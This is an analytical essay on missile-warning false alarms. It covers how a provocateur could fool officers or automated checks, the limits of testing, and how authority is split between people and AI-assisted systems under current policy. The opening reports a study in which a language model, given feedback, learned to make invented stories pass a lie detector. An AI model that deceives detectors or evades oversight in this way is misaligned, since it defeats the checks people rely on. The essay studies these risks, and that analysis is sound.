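Practice also helps a forger. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave people and a language model up to ten attempts to fool a lie-detection program, and showed them its verdict after each one. The model made 54% of invented stories pass as true on its first attempt and 91% within ten. People succeeded with 53% within ten. A provocateur would rarely get such clear feedback from a warning centre, but he might learn something from news reports or from seeing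 bomber crews start their engines.

### A model with two sensors

A simple model with invented numbers shows how timing, practice and knowledge of the rule affect the comparison. A coded rule accepts an attack as real only if two sensors report it, and a provocateur has a 10% chance of imitating each sensor. If the sensors use separate feeds, he has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of fooling the rule. If they share a feed, one forgery corrupts both and his chance is 10%. A human operator accepts a false signal 2% of the time in calm periods and 30% in a crisis.

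If crises take up 5% of the time, a provocateur who cannot choose when to act would fool the operator 3.4% of the time on average, so she would be harder to fool than the rule with a shared feed. A provocateur who can wait for a crisis has a 30% chance of fooling her, which makes her the easier target. Waiting does not help him against the rule unless commanders relax it in a crisis. If they accept an alarm from either sensor alone, his chance of fooling the rule with separate feeds rises from 1% to 19%.

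| Provocateur's position | Rule, separate feeds | Rule, shared feed | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt in a calm period | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| One attempt in a crisis | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 attempts on the rule, 1 on the operator in a crisis | 4% | 34% | 30% |
| 36 attempts on the rule, 1 on the operator in a crisis | 30% | 98% | 30% |
| Knows the rule and can imitate each sensor half the time, one attempt in a crisis | 25% | 50% | 30% |

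Extra attempts change the ranking only if the provocateur gets more of them against one target than the other. People who discover a fake become more careful, as Pakistan's government did when it tightened its procedures after the hoax call. An automated rule that rejects bad messages without telling anyone may let him keep trying. The rule becomes the easier target if he gets four attempts with a shared feed, or 36 with separate feeds. Both figures hold only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If he has no access to the radar data, he will fail however often he tries.

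Knowing the automated rule helps a provocateur only if it improves his forgeries. If the sensors have separate feeds, the rule becomes easier to fool than the operator in a crisis once he can imitate each sensor about 55% of the time. If they share a feed, the threshold drops to 30%.

Whether copying a rule across sites helps a provocateur depends on how many sites he must fool. Suppose four command posts use the same rule and the same feed. They will all give the same verdict, so his chance is 10% whether he needs to convince one post or all four. If four operators judged independently in a crisis, each with a 30% chance of accepting the signal, all four would accept it only 0.8% of the time, but at least one would accept it 76% of the time. Real officers share training and talk to each other, which would move both figures towards 30%.

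The operator's 30% is the least certain number in the model. With separate feeds, the provocateur imitates both sensors only 1% of the time, so nearly all of the operator's mistakes in a crisis would come from accepting an alarm that at least one sensor did not support. Zardari's staff made a similar mistake when they skipped verification. If the operator always required support from both sensors, she would be no easier to fool than the rule.

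### Making a real attack look false

A deceiver may instead want defenders to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June 1980, even after officers had decided that the data were false. This prompted their question about a real attack preceded by stray data. They also asked whether any checklist could cover every situation. An attacker could condition defenders in minutes instead of months by sending false alarms and then launching while officers were still looking for the fault.

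The two-sensor rule is more vulnerable to a deceiver hiding a real attack, because he only has to silence one sensor. To fake an attack, he must imitate both, which is harder when their feeds are separate. But separate feeds also make a real attack easier to hide. If he has a 10% chance of silencing each feed, he can hide an attack 19% of the time with separate feeds and 10% of the time with a shared one.

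How easily an operator can be fooled depends on whether she is working in a calm period or a crisis. If her sensitivity (d′) is 2 and she accepts 2% of false signals in calm periods, she will dismiss about 52% of real attacks. If she accepts 30% of false signals in a crisis, she will dismiss only about 7% of real attacks. A deceiver who wants a real attack to be dismissed is therefore more likely to fool the operator than the rule in a calm period, and the rule than the operator in a crisis.

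In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig compares Hart and Goldwater's scenario to a modern cyberattack. He warns that training operators to keep this scenario in mind could seriously affect their judgment. An officer who had learned that stray data may precede an attack might treat any fault as a sign of an attack. A provocateur could then use obviously false data and rely on her to suspect an attack.

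A deceiver may be good at making false signals look real but bad at making real ones look false. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, people made 52% of true stories look invented and succeeded about as often at making invented stories look true. The language model made 91% of invented stories pass as true but only 4% of true stories pass as invented. Testing a classifier only against fake attacks would therefore not show how easily someone could make it dismiss a real attack.

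### If someone had staged the famous alarms

In November 1979 the simulated attack looked realistic, but officers dismissed it because the satellites and radars showed nothing. A provocateur could have waited for a Soviet missile test, so that the satellites detected real launches as the false attack appeared. The report would then have passed the nine-line rule's satellite check, which tests only whether there has been a launch, not whether the numbers match. An officer might have noticed that the satellites had detected a few missiles while the display showed hundreds. The radars would still have exposed the deception, but probably not before SAC's crews had started their engines.

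A provocateur staging the Soviet alarm of 1983 would have shown more than five missiles. Someone who controlled the satellite data could have shown hundreds of launches from several bases and given the warning a more believable reliability rating. Petrov would then have lost his best-known reason for doubt, the small number of missiles, and the one that depended on his expertise, the implausible rating. He could still have distrusted the new system and thought a surprise attack unlikely, but he would have been much easier to fool.

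Both the nine-line rule and the higher Soviet command centres would still have identified this larger attack as false after about fifteen minutes, because of the lack of radar detections. To fool them for longer, the provocateur would have needed to corrupt the radar data too. Even then, if Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

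A provocateur could stage a version of the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch without any false data, by firing a large enough rocket without notice during a crisis. The sensors would correctly detect a real missile, so requiring them to agree would make the alarm more convincing. Officers dismissed the 1995 rocket because it was heading for Spitsbergen, but a provocateur would choose a path that looked threatening. Neither the radar data nor a coded rule could show who had launched the rocket or why. An officer could ask what a single missile would achieve and who would benefit if Russia responded, though she might not find the answers before it landed.

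## Testing false-alarm rejection without real attacks

Estimates of how easily a provocateur could fool an officer or a program are based on invented numbers, partly because nobody has tested either against a real nuclear attack. The available evidence is a long record of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences on possibly threatening detections in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Officers rightly rejected all 147. Because none involved a real attack, the record can show how often officers accept a false alarm but not how often they would dismiss an actual attack.

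### What 147 rejections can prove

The rule of three estimates an upper limit on the failure rate from a run of successes. If the chance of a mistake on each occasion is p, the chance of no mistakes in n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 147 correct rejections, 3/n is about 2%. The record therefore makes it unlikely that officers would wrongly accept more than one such false alarm in fifty. With 98 such alarms a year, that rate would still mean about two wrong acceptances a year.

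Even that limit holds only if future alarms resemble past ones, and many past alarms were easy to reject. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the Soviet Union made about 50 to 60 test launches a year, and that officers quickly dismissed them in conference because the missiles were generally heading in a harmless direction. If most of the 147 detections were test launches, the record mainly shows that officers could tell where a missile was heading. The 3,703 routine conferences are even weaker evidence. Officers held some of them because engineers had moved or reconfigured a sensor, so the officers already knew why the data might look odd.

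The limit also depends on what counts as a mistake. Four alarms in those eighteen months went on to a threat assessment conference. A strict count that treated all four as mistakes would put the error rate at about 3%, with an upper limit of about 6%. Brown nevertheless advised Carter to say that human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated", a claim that even 147 successes in a row could not support.

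A program that answered "false" to every alarm would miss every attack, yet it would fit this record better than a careful officer would. An officer who wrongly accepts 2% of false alarms has only a 5% chance of rejecting all 147, while the program is certain to reject them all. Anyone judging by the record alone would therefore favour the program by about twenty to one.

Petrov's decision is a sample of one. If only one Soviet officer in twenty would have rejected that alarm, there was still a 5% chance that such an officer was on duty, so his success can't rule out a rate that low. He also wasn't chosen at random, since he became famous for rejecting the alarm. People differ in ability at similar tasks, as the title of *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* indicates.

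### Why people miss rare targets

Laboratory experiments can measure misses because the experimenters decide when a target appears. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reported that people miss many more targets when targets are rare. In later experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30 or 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed.

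*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of trials in one condition and in about half in the other. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices. The 1.8 average is probably too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

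Some of this reluctance is sensible, since Bayes' rule requires stronger evidence for a rarer event. The reluctance becomes dangerous if missing an attack would be disastrous, or if the chance of an attack rises in a crisis faster than officers abandon their peacetime habits.

Feedback may make those habits stronger. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right. But an officer at a missile warning centre who rejects an alarm learns within about half an hour that no missile has landed, and in peacetime this happens after every rejected alarm.

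People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), players of an airport-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and a nuclear attack is much rarer than even those items.

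The comparison with warning centres is imperfect because these people had to find an object in a cluttered picture, whereas an alarm tells an officer where to look. Some misses were also careless. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that misses fell readily when people could correct a hasty answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses to wandering attention, which a siren should help with. The experiments are more worrying for attacks that set off no alarm, because an officer would have to notice them unprompted. Software is not subject to mind wandering, and its criterion shifts with experience only if its designers let it.

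### Substitutes for an attack

Testers can replace the missing attacks in several ways, each with a different gap.

| Method | What testers can measure | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Both error rates, on invented events | Whether a real attack would resemble the invented ones |
| Announced exercise | Speed, and whether people follow procedure | Whether people would believe an attack they did not expect |
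| Replay of recorded data | Errors on past false alarms and missile tests | Errors on new kinds of signal |
| Silent running beside the live system | How often a new check accepts live false alarms | Missed attacks, and how officers would act if they relied on the check |
| Hidden test signals | Whether people detect a fake attack on an ordinary shift | Whether they would detect an attack unlike the fakes |

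Only simulation can supply thousands of attacks for testing. But Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a failure rate measured in testing predicts the rate in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of real inputs, and nobody has a representative sample of nuclear attacks. If the same people write the simulated attacks and the rule for rejecting alarms, both will contain the same assumptions, for instance that an attack would be massive.

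Exercises have a different problem, because people who know an exercise has begun expect an attack. Their performance is some evidence of how they would behave if they were already convinced that war was coming, but little evidence of how they would behave when they had no reason to expect an attack.

Replay uses real sensor data, including its noise. Recordings of Soviet missile tests could show whether a check detects launches, though not whether it recognises an attack. However, designers may fit their rule to the recordings. Anyone who has studied the Petrov alarm can write a rule that rejects it, so the nine-line rule's success on the famous cases is weak evidence for the rule. Testers can reduce this problem by withholding some recordings from the designers.

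In silent running, a new check receives live data and records its verdicts, but nobody acts on them. This is safe if the equipment has no way to send messages out, but it is slow. With 98 possibly threatening detections a year, the check would have to run for about three years without a mistake to show that its rate of wrong acceptance is below 1%, and about thirty-one years to show that it is below 0.1%.

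### Hidden tests at airports

Airport screeners have much the same problem as warning officers, since they almost never see a real bomb. Many countries use a system called threat image projection, which adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends people carrying prohibited items through checkpoints.

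Such tests are hard to keep secret. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a contractor repeated TSA's covert tests at 40 airports in 2015, and screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. TSA officials suspected that the earlier tests had not stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

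Screeners can also recognise projected images as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 test images. They judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport normally found 88% of the test images, but they may have found some of them by recognising that they were fake. Better fakes are possible, since only 8% of the images with a weapon inside a bag had either problem, compared with 65% of those with a weapon among loose items in a tray.

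Hidden tests can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of trials. Adding 50 test trials to 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. Other remedies, including a forced delay before answering, have failed to eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets.

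The benefit did not spread to targets that the tests left out. When students had to look for both T and O but every test contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that the tests drew students' eyes towards shapes like the tested letter rather than making them search more thoroughly. A warning centre that always tested its officers with a massive attack from Soviet missile fields might make them better at detecting that attack but no better at detecting a single missile from a submarine.

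The tests also change the situation they are meant to measure. In the first experiment, the tests raised the share of trials containing a target from 10% to 25%, so the hit rate measured during testing may be higher than the hit rate without tests.

In a warning centre, frequent tests would give officers another innocent explanation for every alarm. Suppose officers know they will receive one hidden test a month, indistinguishable from a real attack. In the earlier crisis example, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 91% to about 56%. Commanders could suspend the tests in a crisis and tell the officers, but the tests would measure only peacetime behaviour.

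### When a test becomes an alarm

A baggage screener who mistakes a fake image for a real threat searches a bag, but a hidden test of a missile warning system could set off military preparations. In June 1980, SAC sent crews to start their engines about two minutes after the first false missiles appeared, so anyone running a hidden test there would have had to reveal it almost at once.

Test data have caused several false alarms that officers then had to reject, including the one in November 1979. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes an earlier one on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida, and NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred. The operators had been running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite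 came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

Advance notice makes a test safer, as it did in March 1980, but it also lets officers know that there is no attack. A test of whether officers believe an alarm has to leave them in some doubt about whether it is real, and that doubt is dangerous on a live system.

### The limits of testing software

Engineers can test a program on a separate computer, with no risk of alarming anybody. Testing still cannot establish that a program almost never fails if it runs continuously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a formula for the average testing time before the first failure:

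test time ≈ R × K × t / P

R is the time each test takes, K the number of inputs the program receives per hour, t the length of a mission in hours, and P the highest acceptable chance of failure during the mission. Suppose a flight-control program receives ten inputs a second and may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. If tests ran at normal speed, engineers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

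If the program instead received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, the average would be 16 days. A rule that judges a few hundred alarms a year is much closer to this easy case. To show that such a rule wrongly accepts fewer than one false alarm in a million, engineers need three million correct rejections, by the statistical rule of three. At a tenth of a second each, those tests would take about three and a half days. The software that turns a satellite's readings into alarms is harder to test because it runs all the time.

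In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. They argue that this shifts the uncertainty to whether the test equipment works properly and identifies the right answers.

Testing also cannot easily show that two programs fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If a shared weakness makes them fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of joint failure a thousandfold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence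 would predict. Backup software written by different programmers may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

Correcting errors brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article includes test data from a command and control system. When engineers extended the total testing time almost twelvefold, the system's average time between failures increased less than fourfold. Each correction can also introduce a new error, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the corrected program.

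### What organisations learn from near misses

With no attacks to learn from, a warning organisation must rely heavily on its near misses. Sagan doubts that organisations learn well from them. His book disputes researchers who think that redundancy, training and trial-and-error learning can make dangerous technologies very safe. He argues that the people responsible for a near miss have reasons to hide it, blame an operator or describe it as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy also keeps the details from others who could learn from them.

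NORAD's history partly supports him. NORAD had no records of its equipment's false messages before June 1980, so nobody could have known whether the problem was getting worse. Seven months after test data had twice entered the live system, Hart and Goldwater listed a contractor's preliminary finding that test safety procedures appeared "excellent", though the procedures may have improved by then. NORAD did learn, but only after several alarms had become public. Its separate test site began limited operation on 29 September 1980, less than four months after the June alarms.

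Organisations that test themselves can still fail to use the results. TSA sent airports recommendations after each six-month round of covert tests, but GAO found that TSA neither required airports to follow the recommendations nor tracked whether they did. TSA agreed to start tracking this.

### Is code easier to validate than people?

Code is much easier to validate than human judgment when the false alarms come from faults and innocent events. To show that wrong acceptances are rarer than one in a thousand, engineers need 3,000 correct rejections. A program could finish these tests in five minutes, but an officer who took ten minutes over each case would need 500 hours, during which she would tire, learn and perhaps start to recognise the tests. Her result would also apply only to her, whereas every copy of a program follows the same rule.

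Engineers can sometimes prove how a short program will behave as well as test it. Littlewood and Strigini note that software protecting a nuclear reactor can in principle consist of a few lines with no operating system. If a rule for confirming attacks were that short, engineers could prove that it would never confirm one without detections from both satellites and radars. No exercise could prove that an officer would always follow the same rule. But the proof would not cover the sensors, and Oko's designers could have tested their checks on millions of simulated launches without thinking to include sunlit clouds.

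A provocateur doesn't choose his signals at random, so the rule of three no longer applies and much of this advantage disappears. Testers have to imitate him instead. TSA's "red teams" base their covert tests on intelligence about current threats, but GAO notes that the tests differ from one airport to another, which makes the results hard to compare. A red team can also repeat its attacks more freely on a copy of a program than on an officer. If the team fails against both, it learns that its own tricks don't work, but not how likely a better-informed deceiver is to succeed.

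## Dividing authority between people and coded checks

A military can use both an officer and a coded check. It can let the officer veto a response that the check would otherwise trigger, or let the check block a response that the officer wants. It can require both the officer's approval and a passed check before anyone uses force, or allow either one to start a response alone.

Suppose the officer wrongly accepts a share Fₚ of false triggers and misses a share Mₚ of real attacks, and the check's rates are F꜀ and M꜀. If their errors are independent and a response needs both, then

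false acceptances = Fₚ × F꜀
misses = 1 − (1 − Mₚ) × (1 − M꜀)

A veto on either side gives the same rates as a requirement to agree, because in each case a response goes ahead only if officer and check both accept the trigger. If either can start a response alone, then

false acceptances = 1 − (1 − Fₚ) × (1 − F꜀)
misses = Mₚ × M꜀

The table uses the officer from the earlier example, who accepts 20% of false alarms and misses 5% of real ones, and a hypothetical check that accepts 1% and misses 10%. In the last two columns, she repeats the check's result four times out of five and judges independently otherwise.

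| Who must accept the trigger | False acceptances, independent | Misses, independent | False acceptances, officer follows screen | Misses, officer follows screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Officer alone | 20% | 5% | 4.8% | 9% |
| Both | 0.2% | 14.5% | 0.84% | 10.9% |
| Either | 20.8% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 8.1% |

An officer who usually follows the screen rejects more false alarms herself but adds little as a second opinion. Requiring her agreement cuts the check's false acceptances by about a sixth, compared with four-fifths when she judges independently. In the earlier peacetime example, a satellite alarm leaves a 1% chance of attack. If officer and check both accept that alarm, the commander receives the same two confirmations in either case, but the chance of attack rises to about 81% with an independent officer and 52% with one who usually follows the screen.

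### When the officer runs out of time

The two vetoes and the requirement to agree have the same error rates only if everyone answers in time. Suppose the independent officer fails to decide by the deadline one time in ten. If she has only a veto, the machine's decision stands when she is late, and the pair accept 0.28% of false triggers and miss 14% of attacks. If a response needs her active consent, they accept 0.18% of false triggers and miss 23% of attacks.

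Patriot's operators could only veto engagements in automatic mode, while semi-automatic mode required their consent. A coded check can likewise have only the power to veto an officer's action, or its approval can be required. If the check breaks, the officer can still act in the first case but not in the second.

Requiring the officer and the rule to agree also takes time. The nine-line rule accepts a submarine attack as real three minutes before the missiles land. If the officer starts assessing the sensor data only then and takes two minutes, the president has one minute left. She can avoid adding any delay by assessing the data while the rule is running, which also means she forms her view before she sees the rule's verdict.

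Whether the extra misses matter depends on the response. Crews can shut bomber engines down again but cannot recall a missile, so it makes sense to let either the officer or the check order an engine start and to require both for a missile launch. SAC had a rule something like the first in June 1980, when its duty officer could send crews to their aircraft without waiting for NORAD's assessment. Letting either one give the order is also the easiest arrangement for a provocateur to exploit, since he needs to fool only one of them.

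### Two judges and one source of data

An officer who never defers to the screen can still make the same mistakes as the check if both use the same data. Suppose the check accepts 1% of false triggers. Half of these acceptances come from corrupted data that would also mislead her, and she accepts 20% of the others. Together they accept 0.6% of false triggers. Training her until she accepts only 2% of the others lowers this to 0.51%. Giving her a separate data feed, so that only a tenth of the check's false acceptances would also mislead her, lowers it to 0.28% without extra training.

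When an officer and a coded check rely on the same data, a provocateur makes them more likely to err together, because he will attack those data if he can reach them. Requiring the two to agree then gives almost no protection, however conscientious the officer is. The requirement protects against him only to the extent that it forces him to produce a second forgery.

Several people can also share a mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led the snipers and gunners to expect the enemy there, much as the first attack in the Gulf of Tonkin led the crews to expect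 another.

Ramos thinks that software comparing sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it decide. The software could have helped only if it had evidence that his men lacked, such as the position of every friendly soldier.

### A check that can only stop or delay

An automated check that can only block or delay a response cannot start a war by mistake, which is the usual fear about automation. A person still has to give the order and answer for it. The Soviet command system had such a safeguard, if the 2001 account is right that no launch order could go out before the warning system had sent its "missile attack" signal.

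But officers may treat a trigger's passing the check as confirmation that it is genuine. In the table, an officer who usually follows the screen lets through nearly every trigger that passes the check.

The check can also block a response to a real attack. Its designers may not have foreseen that kind of attack, or an enemy may have blinded the radars it depends on. A government that plans to retaliate after being hit can limit the harm by lifting the block when sensors confirm nuclear explosions. That would be too late for a government that relies on launch on warning, so it would probably insist on an override.

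The override would have to be harder to use than the ordinary controls. It could require two people to act together, as the Soviet system did for a signal generated by hand. This would stop one frightened leader from using it alone, but not two who believed the same false report.

### What current rules require

American law protects the steps between a president's decision and a launch more clearly than the warning that might prompt the decision. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, from a defence act that became law in December 2024, makes it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The full text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of commanders' messages, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

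That list does not include warning data. If an AI system reported an attack that wasn't happening, the president believed it and crews turned their keys, people would still have taken every required action. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning while people keep the final authority. A learned check that wrongly blocked a valid presidential order might conflict with the policy because it would interfere with how the weapons function.

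The November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping has a similar gap. According to Ford (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, they addressed the fear that leaders would let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover the sensors and software that inform the decision.

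For weapons in general, the main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a congressional researcher's explanation that a person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

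Several of the directive's requirements would suit a warning centre. Data sources must be transparent and auditable, and testing must include adversaries who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended must stop or request further input from the operator, which is a limited form of machine veto. But the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably does not cover a computer that only reports an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require an updated definition. Even that change might not cover software that detects incoming missiles but selects no targets.

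On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders faster adoption of AI and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but its public text does not mention nuclear weapons or missile warning. In a letter citing the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against foreign manipulation intended to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. A provocateur would attempt this kind of manipulation.

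Some members of Congress want firmer limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would also require weapons to have ways for people to intervene, and would create a database of failures and near misses. It draws largely on a Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would require operators to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This would guarantee a human veto over machines without giving machines the power to block human decisions. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

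International texts on military AI in general come closer to addressing the officer who has to judge an alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed as of October 2024. It urges governments to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A provisional May 2025 text from a UN expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect and correct that bias.

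### The argument over human control

Almost nobody in the American debate proposes letting AI decide to launch. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He still wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in using AI for maintenance and operational planning but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. One of his five principles for using AI is meaningful human control over nuclear decisions.

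People disagree mainly about the stages before the decision. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that well-implemented AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning. But better detection would help less against deliberate deception than against faults and innocent events, and it would give officers more reason to defer to the system.

Podvig doubts that human control is much of a safeguard by itself. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, he points out that people already base nuclear decisions on information that computers have processed, and he is not sure it matters much whether AI did the processing. He considers it vital to keep people involved but concludes from the June 1980 alarms that their presence "does not really guarantee anything". He thinks an officer who could not work out that nobody starts a nuclear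 war with five missiles would add little.

Chatham House uses the Petrov alarm to argue for human oversight, although it concedes that programmers could have coded some of his reasons for rejecting the alarm, such as the number of missiles. It argues that programmers cannot anticipate every situation, and that a system trained in one environment may fail in another. It also quotes Blair's view that Petrov had not been conditioned to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final. This is a stronger argument for keeping people who understand the machine and feel free to question it than for keeping an officer trained to follow a checklist.

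Ramos argues more broadly that software calculates but cannot judge. His main concern is ground combat, where soldiers must infer a stranger's intentions, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as high altitude or open ocean. Missile warning looks more like those settings when the task is to detect and track an object, but working out why someone launched it, or whether someone faked it, requires the kind of inference soldiers make in ground combat. The Patriot shootdowns also give reason to doubt that the sky is as easy for sensors as he suggests.

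Automation can greatly reduce staff numbers even when a person stays in charge. Kahn and colleagues report that an American targeting system called Maven let a team of twenty match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. These figures are for targeting staff, but a similar reduction in a warning centre would leave fewer people to notice an error before it reached the commander.

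Chatham House recommends involving people with different expertise, including civilians and scientists, but acknowledges that this could slow a decision. In the example, adding a second independent officer with the same error rates and requiring all three to agree would cut false acceptances from 0.2% to 0.04% but raise misses from 14.5% to about 19%. False acceptances would fall much less if the two officers had the same training and used the same screen, which is a good reason to choose the second from a different background.
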